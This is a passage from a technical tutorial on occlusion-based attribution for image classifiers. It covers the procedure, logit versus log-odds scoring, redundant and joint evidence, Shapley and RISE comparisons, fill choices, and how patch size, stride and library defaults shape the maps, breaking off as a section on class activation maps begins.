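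That reading is plausible, but smoothing could also have uncovered a real similarity that noise had hidden. Both networks classified all of these photographs correctly, so they may well have used some of the same features. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It shows that the similarity of two smoothed maps depends partly on the smoothing, so a comparison between models should use the same smoothing settings for both and include the unsmoothed maps. These results date from 2020 and cover only convolutional networks.

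## Running an occlusion test

An occlusion test covers one patch of an image, runs the classifier again and records how far the class score falls. Zeiler and Fergus used the test to find out whether a classifier recognises the object in a picture or relies on what surrounds it.

### The procedure

Write f(x) for the class score of an image x. The occlusion value of a patch is

value = f(x) − f(x with the patch replaced)

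A positive value means that covering the patch lowered the score, so the patch held evidence for the class. A negative value means that covering it raised the score, so the patch held evidence against the class. The test takes five steps.

1. Choose the output to follow, the fill value, and the patch's size and stride.
2. Run the classifier on the unaltered image and note the score.
3. Cover the patch in the top left corner, run the classifier again, and subtract the new score from the original one.
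4. Restore the image, move the patch by one stride, and repeat until it has visited every position. (Without restoring the image, the covered areas pile up and the numbers no longer describe single patches.)
5. Turn the values into a map, either by storing each one at its patch's centre or by spreading it over all the pixels the patch covered and averaging where patches overlap.

Storing each value at the centre of its patch gives a coarse grid with one cell per measurement. Spreading each value across its patch gives every pixel a number, but that number measures the effect of covering the patches that contained the pixel, not of covering the pixel alone.

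Software packages differ in what they return. *Occlusion sensitivity*, a documentation page for the Python library Xplique, defines the map by applying the formula above to the logit. MONAI, a medical imaging library, returns the probability that remains while the patch is in place, so the lowest values mark the most important areas. By default, MONAI applies softmax only if the image has more than one channel. For a single-channel image, such as a greyscale X-ray, it converts each logit to a probability separately, so the class probabilities need not add up to 1.

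Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the most probable label at each position of the square, which shows what the classifier would predict instead. They tracked the total activation of one feature map too, because the same subtraction works for any number a network computes.

### Strengths of the test

Each occlusion value is the difference between two scores that the classifier produced, with no linear approximation. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input, and connects them with John Stuart Mill's method of difference. Under this method, if two cases differ in only one respect and their outcomes differ, that respect accounts for the difference. This reasoning holds for occlusion only if the fill removes the patch's content without adding anything new.

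Occlusion needs only the classifier's outputs, so *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) groups it with methods that treat the network as a black box. A user can therefore test a classifier that runs on somebody else's server or has no gradients.

The sign of the result is also easier to interpret than the sign of a gradient. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) tested a photograph that a network correctly labelled "cockatoo". Removing parts of the bird's face lowered the network's confidence, while removing parts of its body raised it. They suggest that the body supported the network's second choice, "white wolf".

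### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

In the earlier example of saturation, the probability hardly moved when the target's logit fell from 12 to 10 against a single rival's 3. Recording the logit avoids this problem. Zintgraf and colleagues use another remedy, the log-odds, which can be written as

ln( p_c / (1 − p_c) ) = z_c − ln( sum of exp(z_k) over all other classes k )

With one rival class, this is the difference between the two logits. In the example it falls by the full 2 points, from 9 to 7.

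The logit and the log-odds give different occlusion values when a patch supports a rival class. Suppose the target class has a logit of 5 and the rival a logit of 4, and covering a patch lowers the rival's logit to 2 without changing the target's. The patch's occlusion value is 0 for the logit but −2 for the log-odds, which rise from 1 to 3. In tests on elephant photographs, Zintgraf and colleagues found that logit maps for three kinds of elephant looked alike, because the same features support all three. Maps based on the final probabilities differed and highlighted the ears as the deciding feature.

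The logit is therefore better for finding everything that supports a class, while the log-odds are better for explaining why the classifier ranked that class above the others. Raw probabilities are useful mainly when a decision depends on a probability threshold.

Log-odds are best computed directly from the logits, if available. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by replacing each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K) for N training images and K classes. With 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, this caps every probability at about 0.9992. The 2-point fall in the example then shrinks to about 0.6, so the adjustment brings back part of the saturation that log-odds are meant to remove.

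### Redundant and joint evidence

The six-pixel classifier has the score f = min(1, x1 + x2) + x5 × x6, and every pixel equals 1, so the score is 2. Take a patch of one pixel and a fill of 0. Covering pixel 1 leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and the score stays at 2. The same happens with pixel 2. Covering pixel 5 makes the product 0 and lowers the score to 1, as does covering pixel 6. Pixels 3 and 4 have no effect. The map is

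occlusion = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1)

Occlusion produces the same map as the gradient, but for a different reason. It changes pixels 1 and 2 as much as possible, one at a time, and still misses them because the pixel left visible is enough to keep the score unchanged. The same could happen with a radiograph that has a hospital's mark printed in two corners. If either mark were enough for the classifier, covering them one at a time would make both look irrelevant.

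Pixels 5 and 6 together contribute 1 point, but the occlusion map assigns the full point to each, so it is counted twice. As with gradient times input, the six values add up to the correct total of 2, but only because the double-counted point offsets the missing one.

Both errors have the same cause. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, split a model's output into the effect of each input on its own and the effects of inputs acting together:

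independent effect of i = f(only i) − f(blank)

interaction of i and j = f(only i and j) − f(only i) − f(only j) + f(blank)

Here "only i" means that every other input has its fill value. Interactions among larger groups are defined in a similar way. The full image's score equals the blank image's score plus all the independent effects and interactions.

In the six-pixel example, pixels 1 and 2 each have an independent effect of 1, since either one earns the point alone. Their interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because the second pixel adds nothing once the first is present. Pixels 5 and 6 have independent effects of 0 and an interaction of 1. Deng and colleagues prove that occlusion gives each input its independent effect plus the whole of every interaction it takes part in. Pixel 1 therefore gets 1 − 1 = 0, and pixel 5 gets 0 + 1 = 1. Occlusion subtracts the full overlap between redundant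 pixels from each pixel's score, and adds the full shared contribution of joint pixels to each pixel's score.

The drops in score from removing each object don't usually add up to the original score. Deng and colleagues describe a classifier whose score for "study room" is 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book, where each object is either present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the score is 5. Removing only the book lowers the score by 5, and removing only the desk or only the lamp lowers it by 2, so the three drops add up to 9.

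Patches larger than a single pixel introduce a further error, because every pixel under the patch gets the patch's whole value, including pixels that took no part in the interaction.

### Occlusion as one term of a Shapley value

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, splits interactions evenly. If the six pixels are restored to a blank image one at a time, a pixel's Shapley value is the rise in score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders.

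Pixel 1 gets 1 if it comes before pixel 2 in the order and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.5. Pixel 5 gets 1 if it comes after pixel 6, so its average is also 0.5. All four relevant pixels therefore get 0.5, and the total is 2.

The occlusion value is the credit a pixel gets when it is added last, after all the others. Covert and colleagues describe occlusion as putting all its weight on this one term of the average. They also discuss the opposite test, which restores one pixel to a blank image and measures how much the score rises. This is the credit for being added first. In the example it is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which gives credit to exactly the pixels that occlusion misses.

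Comparing the two tests shows how the pixels interact. Pixels 1 and 2 matter when they are added first but not last, so they are redundant with each other. Pixels 5 and 6 show the reverse pattern, so the classifier needs both. A map of Shapley values does not show this distinction.

Averaging the two tests gives the exact Shapley values here, but only because all the interactions are between pairs. For the study room, the averages are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6 instead of 5. On photographs, the test that restores one patch shows the classifier a small patch on a blank background. This looks nothing like the images the classifier learned from, so the score may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary pictures.

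Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the inputs. Six pixels have 64 subsets, but an image divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches has about 10⁵⁹, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

### Random masks as an answer to redundancy

Covering several places at once can reveal redundant evidence, because some masks will cover both copies of it. RISE (Petsiuk et al., 2018) covers many random combinations of places and scores each pixel by the average class score over the masks that leave it visible.

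In the six-pixel example, suppose each mask keeps each pixel with probability 0.5. When pixel 1 is visible, the first term is always 1 and the second is 1 in the quarter of masks that show both pixels 5 and 6, so the average score is 1.25. When pixel 5 is visible, the first term is 1 in three quarters of the masks and the second is 1 in half of them, so the average is again 1.25.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
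|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Restoring one pixel to a blank image | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RISE, half the pixels kept | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

RISE ranks all four relevant pixels above the two irrelevant ones, but it gives each irrelevant pixel a score of 1, the average over all masks, rather than 0. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE is close to another quantity from game theory, the Banzhaf value, which additionally subtracts the average score over the masks that hide the pixel. In this example, the Banzhaf values are 0.5 for the relevant pixels and 0 for the others, the same as the Shapley values.

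These figures are exact averages over all possible masks. Sampling masks adds noise. With 100 masks, the score of an irrelevant pixel would typically be off by about 0.09, while the gap between relevant and irrelevant pixels is 0.25. Random masks also hide much more of the picture than a single patch does, so the choice of fill matters more.

### Choosing a fill value

No fill is neutral for every image. A fill of zero can be black or a mid-range colour, depending on the preprocessing, and the same is true of zero in gradient times input.

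A constant fill makes areas that already have a similar colour seem less important than they are. In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a black reference image, which favours white pixels and neglects black ones even when the object is black. In the six-pixel example, covering pixel 5 lowers the score by 1 with a black fill, by 0.5 with mid-grey and by 0 with white, because the pixel is already white. Pixels 1 and 2 get 0 with all three fills, so changing the fill does not solve the redundancy problem.

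MONAI can fill the covered patch with the mean of the whole image or the mean of the patch itself. The patch mean removes texture but keeps overall brightness, so it can leave evidence behind if the classifier relies on a dark or bright area. Both options use one number for all colour channels, which also removes any colour cast.

Blurring keeps colours and avoids a sharp outline, but Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove the content. A large, smooth shape such as a mountain remains after blurring. Random pixel values, which *A Taxonomy and Library* credits to Zhou and colleagues (2014), remove the shape but leave a patch of noise.

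By default, MONAI uses a soft-edged mask, which multiplies the pixels by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 at the centre of the patch towards 1 at its edges. This avoids a hard outline but leaves part of the content visible, and the centre still has the drawbacks of a zero fill.

Other methods fill the patch with plausible image content. One is prediction difference analysis, which Zintgraf and colleagues developed from an earlier method for general classifiers.

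1. Take a patch of 10 by 10 pixels and the window of 14 by 14 pixels around it.
2. Draw 10 possible contents for the patch from a normal distribution, given the other pixels in the window.
3. Run the classifier on each version and average the class probabilities.
4. Subtract the log-odds of that average from the log-odds for the original image.

Zintgraf and colleagues filled the patch either with values sampled to fit the surrounding pixels or with the same patch from other photographs. The fills based on surrounding pixels gave maps that were more concentrated on the object, while those from other photographs gave too much importance to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

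With a sampled fill, a patch scores highly only if it matters to the classifier and its content is hard to predict from its surroundings. This can hide evidence. If a classifier relied on blue sky, the sampler would replace one piece of blue sky with another, and the score would hardly change. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) adds that the normal distribution does not depend on anything outside the small window, and that analyzing one image with a large model can take more than an hour.

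Inpainting fills the gap with a generative model, which can take the whole image into account. FIDO-CA, one of the methods in Covert and colleagues' survey, works this way. But a good generative model might paint a dog's face back onto a dog, leaving the score unchanged even if the classifier depends on the face.

Covert and colleagues favour filling the occluded region with samples of what could plausibly be there, and argue that only this approach is consistent with the rules of probability. Sarpong and Commey note that it gives the same results as inserting reference values only if the features are independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. A grey square tests how the classifier responds when a region turns grey, while a plausible fill tests how much the classifier depends on information that only that region provides. A constant fill is often more informative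 for finding features that the classifier uses, including those repeated nearby, provided that the square itself does not affect the answer.

### When the patch acts as evidence

A hard-edged square adds four straight lines and a uniform surface to the picture, and a classifier may respond to these. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels shifted predictions towards unrelated classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which researchers blacked out regions of a flatworm photograph, leaving a pattern of squares that looked somewhat like a crossword. A ResNet-50 then classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whether the researchers had removed the most important regions, the least important or a random selection.

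The bias can make an explanation useless. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* also tested LIME, which covers random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. LIME's explanations were inconsistent and could not be told apart from random ones. With a vision transformer, a user can avoid the problem by deleting the tokens for a region instead of painting over it. In the flatworm example, a transformer kept its original answer or gave a reasonable label for what remained. However, deleting tokens requires access to the model's internal processing, so occlusion loses the advantage of working without it.

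These experiments removed many regions at once. Covering a single small square leaves most of the photograph intact, so it should bias the score less. RISE is more susceptible to this bias because it hides about half of the image. But even a small bias can matter in an occlusion map, because most patches change the score only slightly.

The simplest check is to repeat the test with two or three very different fills, keeping everything else the same. The table lists what some common patterns probably mean.

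| Black fill | Image-mean fill | Blur | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Score falls | Score falls | The area contains evidence for the class |
| Score falls | Little change | Little change | The black square may itself be affecting the score |
| Little change | Score falls | Score falls | The area was already dark |
| Score falls | Score falls | Little change | The evidence is a broad shape or colour that survives blurring |
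| Little change | Little change | Little change | The area is irrelevant, or other evidence makes up for its loss |

When the fills give different results, it helps to check the most probable label at each position, as in Zeiler and Fergus's maps. If covering part of a dog changes the label to "crossword puzzle", the square itself is a likely cause, whereas "tennis ball" is a reasonable label if there is a ball in the picture. It also helps to check the score when the patch covers plain background. If a black square on an empty wall lowers the score by 0.5 and a fill matching the wall does not, a fall of 0.5 elsewhere on the black-fill map is weak evidence that the covered area mattered.

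## Choosing the patch size and stride for occlusion

The patch size limits how precisely an occlusion map can locate evidence, and the stride largely determines how many times the classifier has to run. The user has to choose both before knowing how large the evidence is. With a poor choice, the map can be blank or mark an area several times larger than the evidence.

### The number of runs

On a square image of side H, a patch of side p that moves s pixels at a time has

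n = (H − p)/s + 1

positions along each side, rounded down if the division leaves a remainder. The whole image takes n² runs, plus one for the unaltered picture. For a 16-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the counts are:

| Stride | Positions per side | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 196 |
| 8 | 27 | 729 |
| 1 | 209 | 43,681 |

Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of classifier runs. The patch size has much less effect. At stride 8, a 48-pixel patch takes 529 runs, compared with 729 for a 16-pixel patch, because the larger patch reaches the far edge of the image in fewer steps.

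The number of model runs becomes prohibitive on very large images. Covering an 8,192 × 8,192-pixel image with non-overlapping 8-pixel squares takes 1,048,576 runs. For microscope slides of tissue, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes occlusion as feasible only on selected tiles. Processing several covered copies at once saves time but doesn't reduce the number of copies to process. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, processes one copy per call by default, so raising that number is an easy way to save time on a graphics card.

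### How the patch blurs the evidence

Suppose that each pixel i contributes an amount e(i) to the score, that these contributions simply add up, and that the fill removes them completely. Along one row of pixels, a patch that starts at pixel k then has the occlusion value

V(k) = e(k) + e(k + 1) + … + e(k + p − 1)

An occlusion map is the true evidence blurred by a window as wide as the patch. With a patch p pixels wide and a stride of 1, a single pixel of evidence affects p positions along each side, and an object w pixels wide affects w + p − 1. With a 53-pixel patch, a 19-pixel object affects 71 positions per side, nearly four times its width.

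Spreading each value over the pixels under the patch, and averaging where patches overlap, blurs the evidence again. A pixel at distance d from the evidence shares p − d of its p patches with it, so its value is

A = e × (p − d)/p, for d smaller than p

This is a tent shape 2p − 1 pixels wide. A 16-pixel patch turns one pixel of evidence into a spot 31 pixels wide.

A smaller stride samples the image at more places but does not remove this blur, because each measurement still covers a whole patch. A stride of half the patch width captures most of the remaining detail, since a window p pixels wide cancels any pattern that repeats every p pixels and weakens finer ones. For a 16-pixel patch, reducing the stride from 8 to 1 takes 60 times as many runs and mainly makes the picture smoother.

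A stride larger than the patch leaves gaps. With a 16-pixel patch at stride 32, about three quarters of the image goes untested. Captum stops with an error in this case. The documentation for xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow*, another Python tool, warns of the gaps instead.

Small patches reduce the blur but also weaken the signal. If contributions add up and the evidence fills a square 84 pixels wide, a 5-pixel patch removes only 0.35 per cent of it. A patch 5 pixels wide also has 0.8 pixels of edge per covered pixel, compared with 0.08 for one 50 pixels wide, so if the classifier responds to the edges themselves, they will distort the small patch's result more. This may be one reason MathWorks' MATLAB guide, *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion*, warns that smaller masks can give noisier maps. Large patches, however, remove several features at once.

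These formulas describe only the blur. In a real network, contributions also interact. Sarpong and Commey note that occlusion is biased when the features outside the patch are not independent of those inside it.

### A two-pixel patch on the six-pixel example

The six-pixel classifier has the score f = min(1, x1 + x2) + x5 × x6, and every pixel equals 1. Covering one pixel at a time missed the redundant pair, pixels 1 and 2, but a two-pixel patch can cover both.

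With a fill of 0 and a stride of 1, the patch has five positions. Covering pixels 1 and 2, 4 and 5, or 5 and 6 lowers the score from 2 to 1. Covering pixels 2 and 3, or 3 and 4, changes nothing. The drops in score, in order of position, are therefore (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). Averaging the drops from the patches that cover each pixel gives the second row of this table.

| Patch and stride | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
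|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel, stride 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 pixels, stride 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 pixels, stride 2, from pixel 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 pixels, stride 2, from pixel 2 | not covered | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | not covered |
| 3 pixels, stride 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The two-pixel patch at stride 1 reveals the redundant pair, but the map has two new errors. Pixel 4, which has no effect on the score, gets as much credit as pixel 2. Pixels 1 and 2 have identical roles, but pixel 1 gets twice as much credit because it lies at the edge, where only one patch covers it. With a three-pixel patch, both irrelevant pixels get more credit than pixel 2.

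At stride 2, the result depends on where the grid starts. If it starts at pixel 1, the patches happen to line up with the pairs, and the map marks exactly the four relevant pixels. If it starts at pixel 2, no patch covers pixels 1 and 2 together, so the map misses the redundant pair. Adding a partial patch at each end would not help, because covering pixel 1 alone has no effect.

A short calculation shows when the starting point can matter. Suppose a feature occupies D pixels, from a to a + D − 1. A patch covers all of it if the patch starts anywhere from a + D − p to a, which is a choice of p − D + 1 positions. Starting points s pixels apart are certain to include one of them only if s is no larger than that number. Away from the image's borders, a grid is therefore guaranteed to cover every feature up to

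D = p − s + 1

pixels wide. A two-pixel patch needs a stride of 1 to be certain of covering a two-pixel feature. A 16-pixel patch at stride 8 is certain to cover features up to 9 pixels wide, but at stride 16 the guarantee shrinks to a single pixel. For redundant evidence, D has to span both copies and everything between them, so two hospital marks in opposite corners of a radiograph are out of reach for any patch of reasonable size.

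Shifting the grid reduces the stride in stages. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) uses shifted grids with a chest X-ray classifier that scores patches separately and averages the results. It averages the maps from these grids, which reduces blocky artefacts. With patches p pixels wide and shifts o pixels apart, this takes (p/o)² maps. In occlusion, a grid of touching 16-pixel patches and its copies shifted by 8 pixels together contain the same positions as a single grid at stride 8, so a user can run the coarse grid first and add the shifted ones later without wasting any runs.

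### Experiments with patch size

Bansal and colleagues tested what happens when the patch does not match the size of the object. They made two images of a tennis ball on an empty background of 224 by 224 pixels, with the ball 19 pixels wide in one and 84 in the other. They slid patches of 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels over both. For the small ball, the marked region grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. For the large ball, the maps were blank with patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels.

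The blur formula predicts the first result, since the number of affected positions per side grows from 23 with the smallest patch to 71 with the largest. The blank maps also make sense, because a large ball with a small hole in it is still recognisable. But they may also be partly due to Bansal and colleagues recording the probability, which was 0.998 for "tennis ball". At that level, a fall of 1 in the log-odds lowers the probability by only about 0.003. A map of the logit might not have been blank at those patch sizes.

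They also measured the effect of patch size at stride 3, using the same 1,735 photographs and the same ordinary and adversarially trained networks as in their gradient tests. They compared each map made with a 29-pixel patch to maps made with patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels. On average, changing the patch size altered occlusion maps more than changing the number of noisy copies altered SmoothGrad maps. Adversarial training, which had made gradient maps much steadier, did not make occlusion maps significantly more consistent.

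Changing the patch size from 53 pixels to 52 or 54 barely altered the maps, but even this affected their localisation error, which measures how well a map picks out the main object in the photograph. For the ordinary networks, the standard deviation of this error was about 10 per cent of the mean. Such scores usually depend on a cut-off between marked and unmarked pixels, so a slight change in a map's values can move many pixels across it.

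The way Bansal and colleagues enlarged their maps may have added to the effect. By their formula, a 53-pixel patch gives a grid of 58 by 58 cells and a 54-pixel patch gives 57 by 57. They stretched both grids to the full 224 pixels, which moves the value for the first 53-pixel patch almost to the edge of the image, although the patch's centre lies 26 pixels from the edge. This makes the map about 1.29 times too large with the 53-pixel patch and 1.31 times too large with the 54-pixel one. Drawing each value at the centre of its patch avoids this distortion.

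Bansal and colleagues point out that accuracy scores averaged over a dataset do not reflect how much individual maps change. A benchmark can therefore make the patch size look unimportant even when changing it alters the explanation of a particular image. The tennis ball example uses only two artificial pictures, but the results on photographs support the same concern, at least for convolutional networks.

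### Software defaults

Default settings differ enough between libraries to produce different maps of the same photograph. Xplique uses a 3-pixel patch with a stride of 3. The current version of MONAI uses a 16-pixel patch that overlaps by a quarter of its width, for a stride of 12, while an earlier version used a 15-pixel patch with a stride of 1. xaitk-saliency uses a 50-pixel patch with a stride of 20. MATLAB's *occlusionSensitivity* sets the patch to 20 per cent of the image's width and the stride to 10 per cent, or 45 and 22 pixels on a 224-pixel image.

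Captum has a default stride of 1 but no default patch size. The PyTorch tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses a 45-pixel patch at stride 9 and recommends a patch large enough to change the object's appearance.

The last two columns below follow from the formulas above. Programs that add cut-off or shifted patches at the edges need somewhat more runs.

| Program | Patch | Stride | Full patches on a 224-pixel image | Widest feature certain to be covered |
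|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xplique | 3 | 3 | 5,476 | 1 |
| MONAI, current | 16 | 12 | 324 | 5 |
| MONAI, earlier | 15 | 1 | 44,100 | 15 |
| xaitk-saliency | 50 | 20 | 81 | 31 |
| MathWorks | 45 | 22 | 81 | 24 |
| PyTorch tutorial | 45 | 9 | 400 | 37 |

Xplique's default patch covers less than 0.02 per cent of a 224×224-pixel photograph, so the occlusion map will often show little but noise. The default suits very small images better.

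The MONAI row assumes a hard-edged patch, but MONAI's default mask is soft. The mask's standard deviation is a quarter of the patch's width, or 4 pixels, while neighbouring patches are 12 pixels apart. The mask therefore never dims a pixel midway between four patch centres by more than about 9 per cent, so the test could easily miss a small feature there. A hard-edged mask or a larger overlap solves the problem.

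With the xaitk-saliency defaults, some pixels lie under four patches and others under six or nine, because the stride of 20 does not divide the patch size of 50 evenly. Adding up the values at each pixel would make this pattern visible in the map, but averaging them removes it.

MathWorks' guide shows how patch size and stride can change the way a map is interpreted. GoogLeNet gave a 23 per cent probability that a mixed-breed dog in a photograph was a miniature poodle. With the default settings, the guide identifies the dog's head, back and ears as the strongest evidence for that class. With a 15-pixel patch and a stride of 10, it describes the back as evidence for two poodle classes, and the mouth and ears as evidence for "Tibetan terrier". The default patch is wide enough to cover several of these parts at once.

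### Multi-scale and adaptive occlusion

Averaging the results from several patch sizes avoids having to choose one. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does this for networks that predict people's judgements of an image's authenticity. It centres squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on every pixel and averages the three changes in score. On a 224-pixel-square image, that would take 150,528 runs of the network.

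A plain average of the maps also favours the largest patch. If the evidence is spread evenly and contributions add up, the 65-pixel patch accounts for 93 per cent of the total. Dividing each value by the patch's area would correct this but magnify the noise from the smallest patches. Showing the maps side by side avoids both problems.

Adaptive methods begin with large patches and test smaller ones only where the large ones had an effect. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, argue that nobody can know the size of the important features in advance. On a 224-pixel image, their method starts with patches 56 pixels wide that overlap by half. It then repeatedly halves the patch size, testing only areas whose value on the map so far is at least midway between the lowest and the highest. On photographs from the COCO dataset, it took 0.94 seconds per image, compared with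 25.87 for RISE. It was nearly as accurate by one measure, with the brightest point of its maps falling on the object in 54.6 per cent of cases, against 55.6 for RISE.

A more recent method comes from Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026), in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*. It divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid, covers each square in turn, and splits a square into quarters if covering it changed the score by more than a quarter of the largest change at that level. The search ends when the squares reach 8 pixels or the runs reach a set limit. Another 127 runs with random masks rank the areas that the search did not split. The search itself takes at most

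17 + 4 × k × m runs

where k is the largest number of squares it splits at any level and m is the number of levels. An 8,192-pixel image has 8 levels, so splitting four squares at each takes at most 145 runs, compared with over a million for a full grid of 8-pixel squares.

Danese and colleagues tested the method on artificial images that each contained one small target. The average number of runs, including the random masks, rose only from 168 for 256-pixel images to between 188 and 222 for 8,192-pixel ones. The top-ranked pixel was inside the target at least 99.5 per cent of the time. On microscope slides with billions of pixels, the method took a median of 176 runs. It ranked tumour areas above other tissue with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.625 for ordinary occlusion with much larger patches.

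Such a search is easiest with a single compact target. With 16 targets in an 8,192-pixel image, the number of runs rose to 772. More seriously, the search may miss redundant evidence at the first step. If two distant squares each contain a copy of the evidence, covering either one alone has no effect, so the search splits neither. Danese and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and Cooper and colleagues note that their method also misses effects that appear only when two distant areas change together.

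Even when a coarse patch finds redundant evidence, refining the patch can lose it. In the six-pixel example, covering the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6) lowers the score by 1, 0 and 1. If the first and last pairs are then split into single pixels, covering pixel 1 or 2 alone doesn't lower the score, while covering pixel 5 or 6 alone lowers it by 1. A program that kept only its finest measurements would therefore discard the redundant pair, pixels 1 and 2. Danese and colleagues' method of combining levels keeps part of the coarse value. Its weights give pixels 1 and 2 a value of 0.125 each here, compared with 1.125 each for pixels 5 and 6.

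Comparing the effect of covering an area with the effects of covering its parts also shows how the evidence interacts. If contributions add up, the changes from covering each part sum to the change from covering the whole area. A smaller sum suggests redundant evidence, as with pixels 1 and 2, where the separate changes sum to 0 but covering both gives a change of 1. A larger sum suggests joint evidence, as with pixels 5 and 6, where the separate changes sum to 2 but covering both gives a change of 1.

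### Patches and transformer tokens

For vision transformers, the occlusion map also depends on how the patch positions line up with the token grid. ViT-B/16 divides a 224-pixel image into 196 tokens of 16 by 16 pixels. A 16-pixel occlusion patch at stride 16 can hide exactly one token at a time. At stride 8, only 196 of the 729 positions hide exactly one token, while 364 hide half of each of two tokens and 169 hide a quarter of each of four. A regular pattern in such a map may reflect these differences rather than the image content.

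*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested whether alignment matters by hiding random patches on a grid offset from the tokens. The general trends stayed the same, but ViT-L, a larger transformer, was notably less accurate than with aligned patches. For a single explanation, starting with an aligned grid is therefore safer, with an offset grid as a separate check.

Transformers can also run with tokens removed rather than painted over. In *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models*, Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025) remove each token in turn, permanently discard the one whose removal lowers the model's confidence most, and repeat until the prediction changes. In one colonoscopy image, this reduced the model's confidence that a polyp was present from 0.99 to 0.44. The first round takes 196 runs and the next 195,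 so discarding ten tokens takes 1,915 runs.

Each round starts with the earlier evidence removed, so this search can find some redundant evidence that a single pass misses, though it isn't guaranteed to. In the six-pixel example, once pixel 5 has been removed, removing any other single pixel leaves the score unchanged, so the next choice is arbitrary.

A patch size and stride that work for one network may not work for another. Nishankar and colleagues used the same attribution settings for all eight of their networks. The brightest point of the occlusion map fell inside a box around the object in 95 per cent of images for ResNet-50, but in 76 per cent for ViT-B/16 and 66 per cent for MaxViT-S, another transformer. A random point would fall inside the box in about 61 per cent of images. The patch size is one of the first things to check when results differ like this, though it may not be the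 cause, since the networks could also rely on different evidence.

### A procedure for sweeping patch sizes

Testing several patch sizes is more informative than searching for one correct size. The following procedure is for a 224-pixel image and uses strides of half the patch width.

1. Choose the output and the fill, and keep them fixed. Cover some plain background with each patch size, and treat changes no larger than those seen there as noise. This is safer than a purely relative threshold, which always selects something to refine even if every change is tiny.
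2. Cover the whole image with 64-pixel patches at stride 32, which takes 36 runs, and again with 32-pixel patches at stride 16, which takes 169. The second pass is a precaution, because a large patch can cover evidence for and against the class at once and the two effects can cancel.
3. Where the score changed by more than the noise, continue with 16-pixel patches at stride 8 and 8-pixel patches at stride 4. Refining one 64-pixel area in this way takes 274 runs. With three such areas, the whole sweep takes about 1,030 runs, compared with 3,959 for all four sizes over the whole image.
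4. Shift the grid by half a stride in both directions and repeat the passes on which the conclusion depends. For a vision transformer, begin with a grid aligned to the tokens.
5. Cover each important area as a whole, then cover its four quarters separately, and compare the sum of the four changes with the change for the whole.

Maps from different patch sizes should be compared mainly by location. Their values are not directly comparable, because a larger patch usually removes more evidence. It also helps to look at each map at its native resolution.

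If covering an area lowers the score at two or more neighbouring patch sizes, and on both the original and the shifted grid, the area probably contains evidence for the class. Its boundary is still uncertain by about the width of the smallest patch that lowered the score.

An area that appears only with large patches may contain redundant evidence or many weak contributions spread widely, so it should stay in the report with that explanation. An effect that appears only with the smallest patches is more doubtful, because a larger patch over the same place should remove the same evidence, unless it also removes something that had been lowering the score. The edges of the small patch may be causing the effect, and trying a different fill can help to test this.

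Anyone publishing an occlusion map should report the patch sizes, the strides, where the grid starts, the output, the fill and how the image's edges were treated. They should also give the software version, because MONAI's change of defaults alone would alter the number of runs by a factor of more than 100.

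## Computing class activation maps at early layers

Gradient saliency and occlusion measure how pixels affect the classifier's output, while class activation mapping starts from the feature maps of a layer inside the network. Most users choose the last convolutional layer. Early layers have much finer grids, but a formula that works well at the last layer can fail completely at an early one.

### Four formulas

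Write A_k(cell) for the activation of channel k in one cell of the chosen layer, and g_k(cell) for the gradient of the class logit with respect to that activation. In this notation, the original CAM is

CAM(cell) = sum over k of w_k × A_k(cell)

where w_k is the weight that connects channel k to the class. To use it on networks that do not end by averaging their feature maps, *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* replaced their last layers and retrained them, which in most cases cost 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy.

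Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by taking the weights from gradients:

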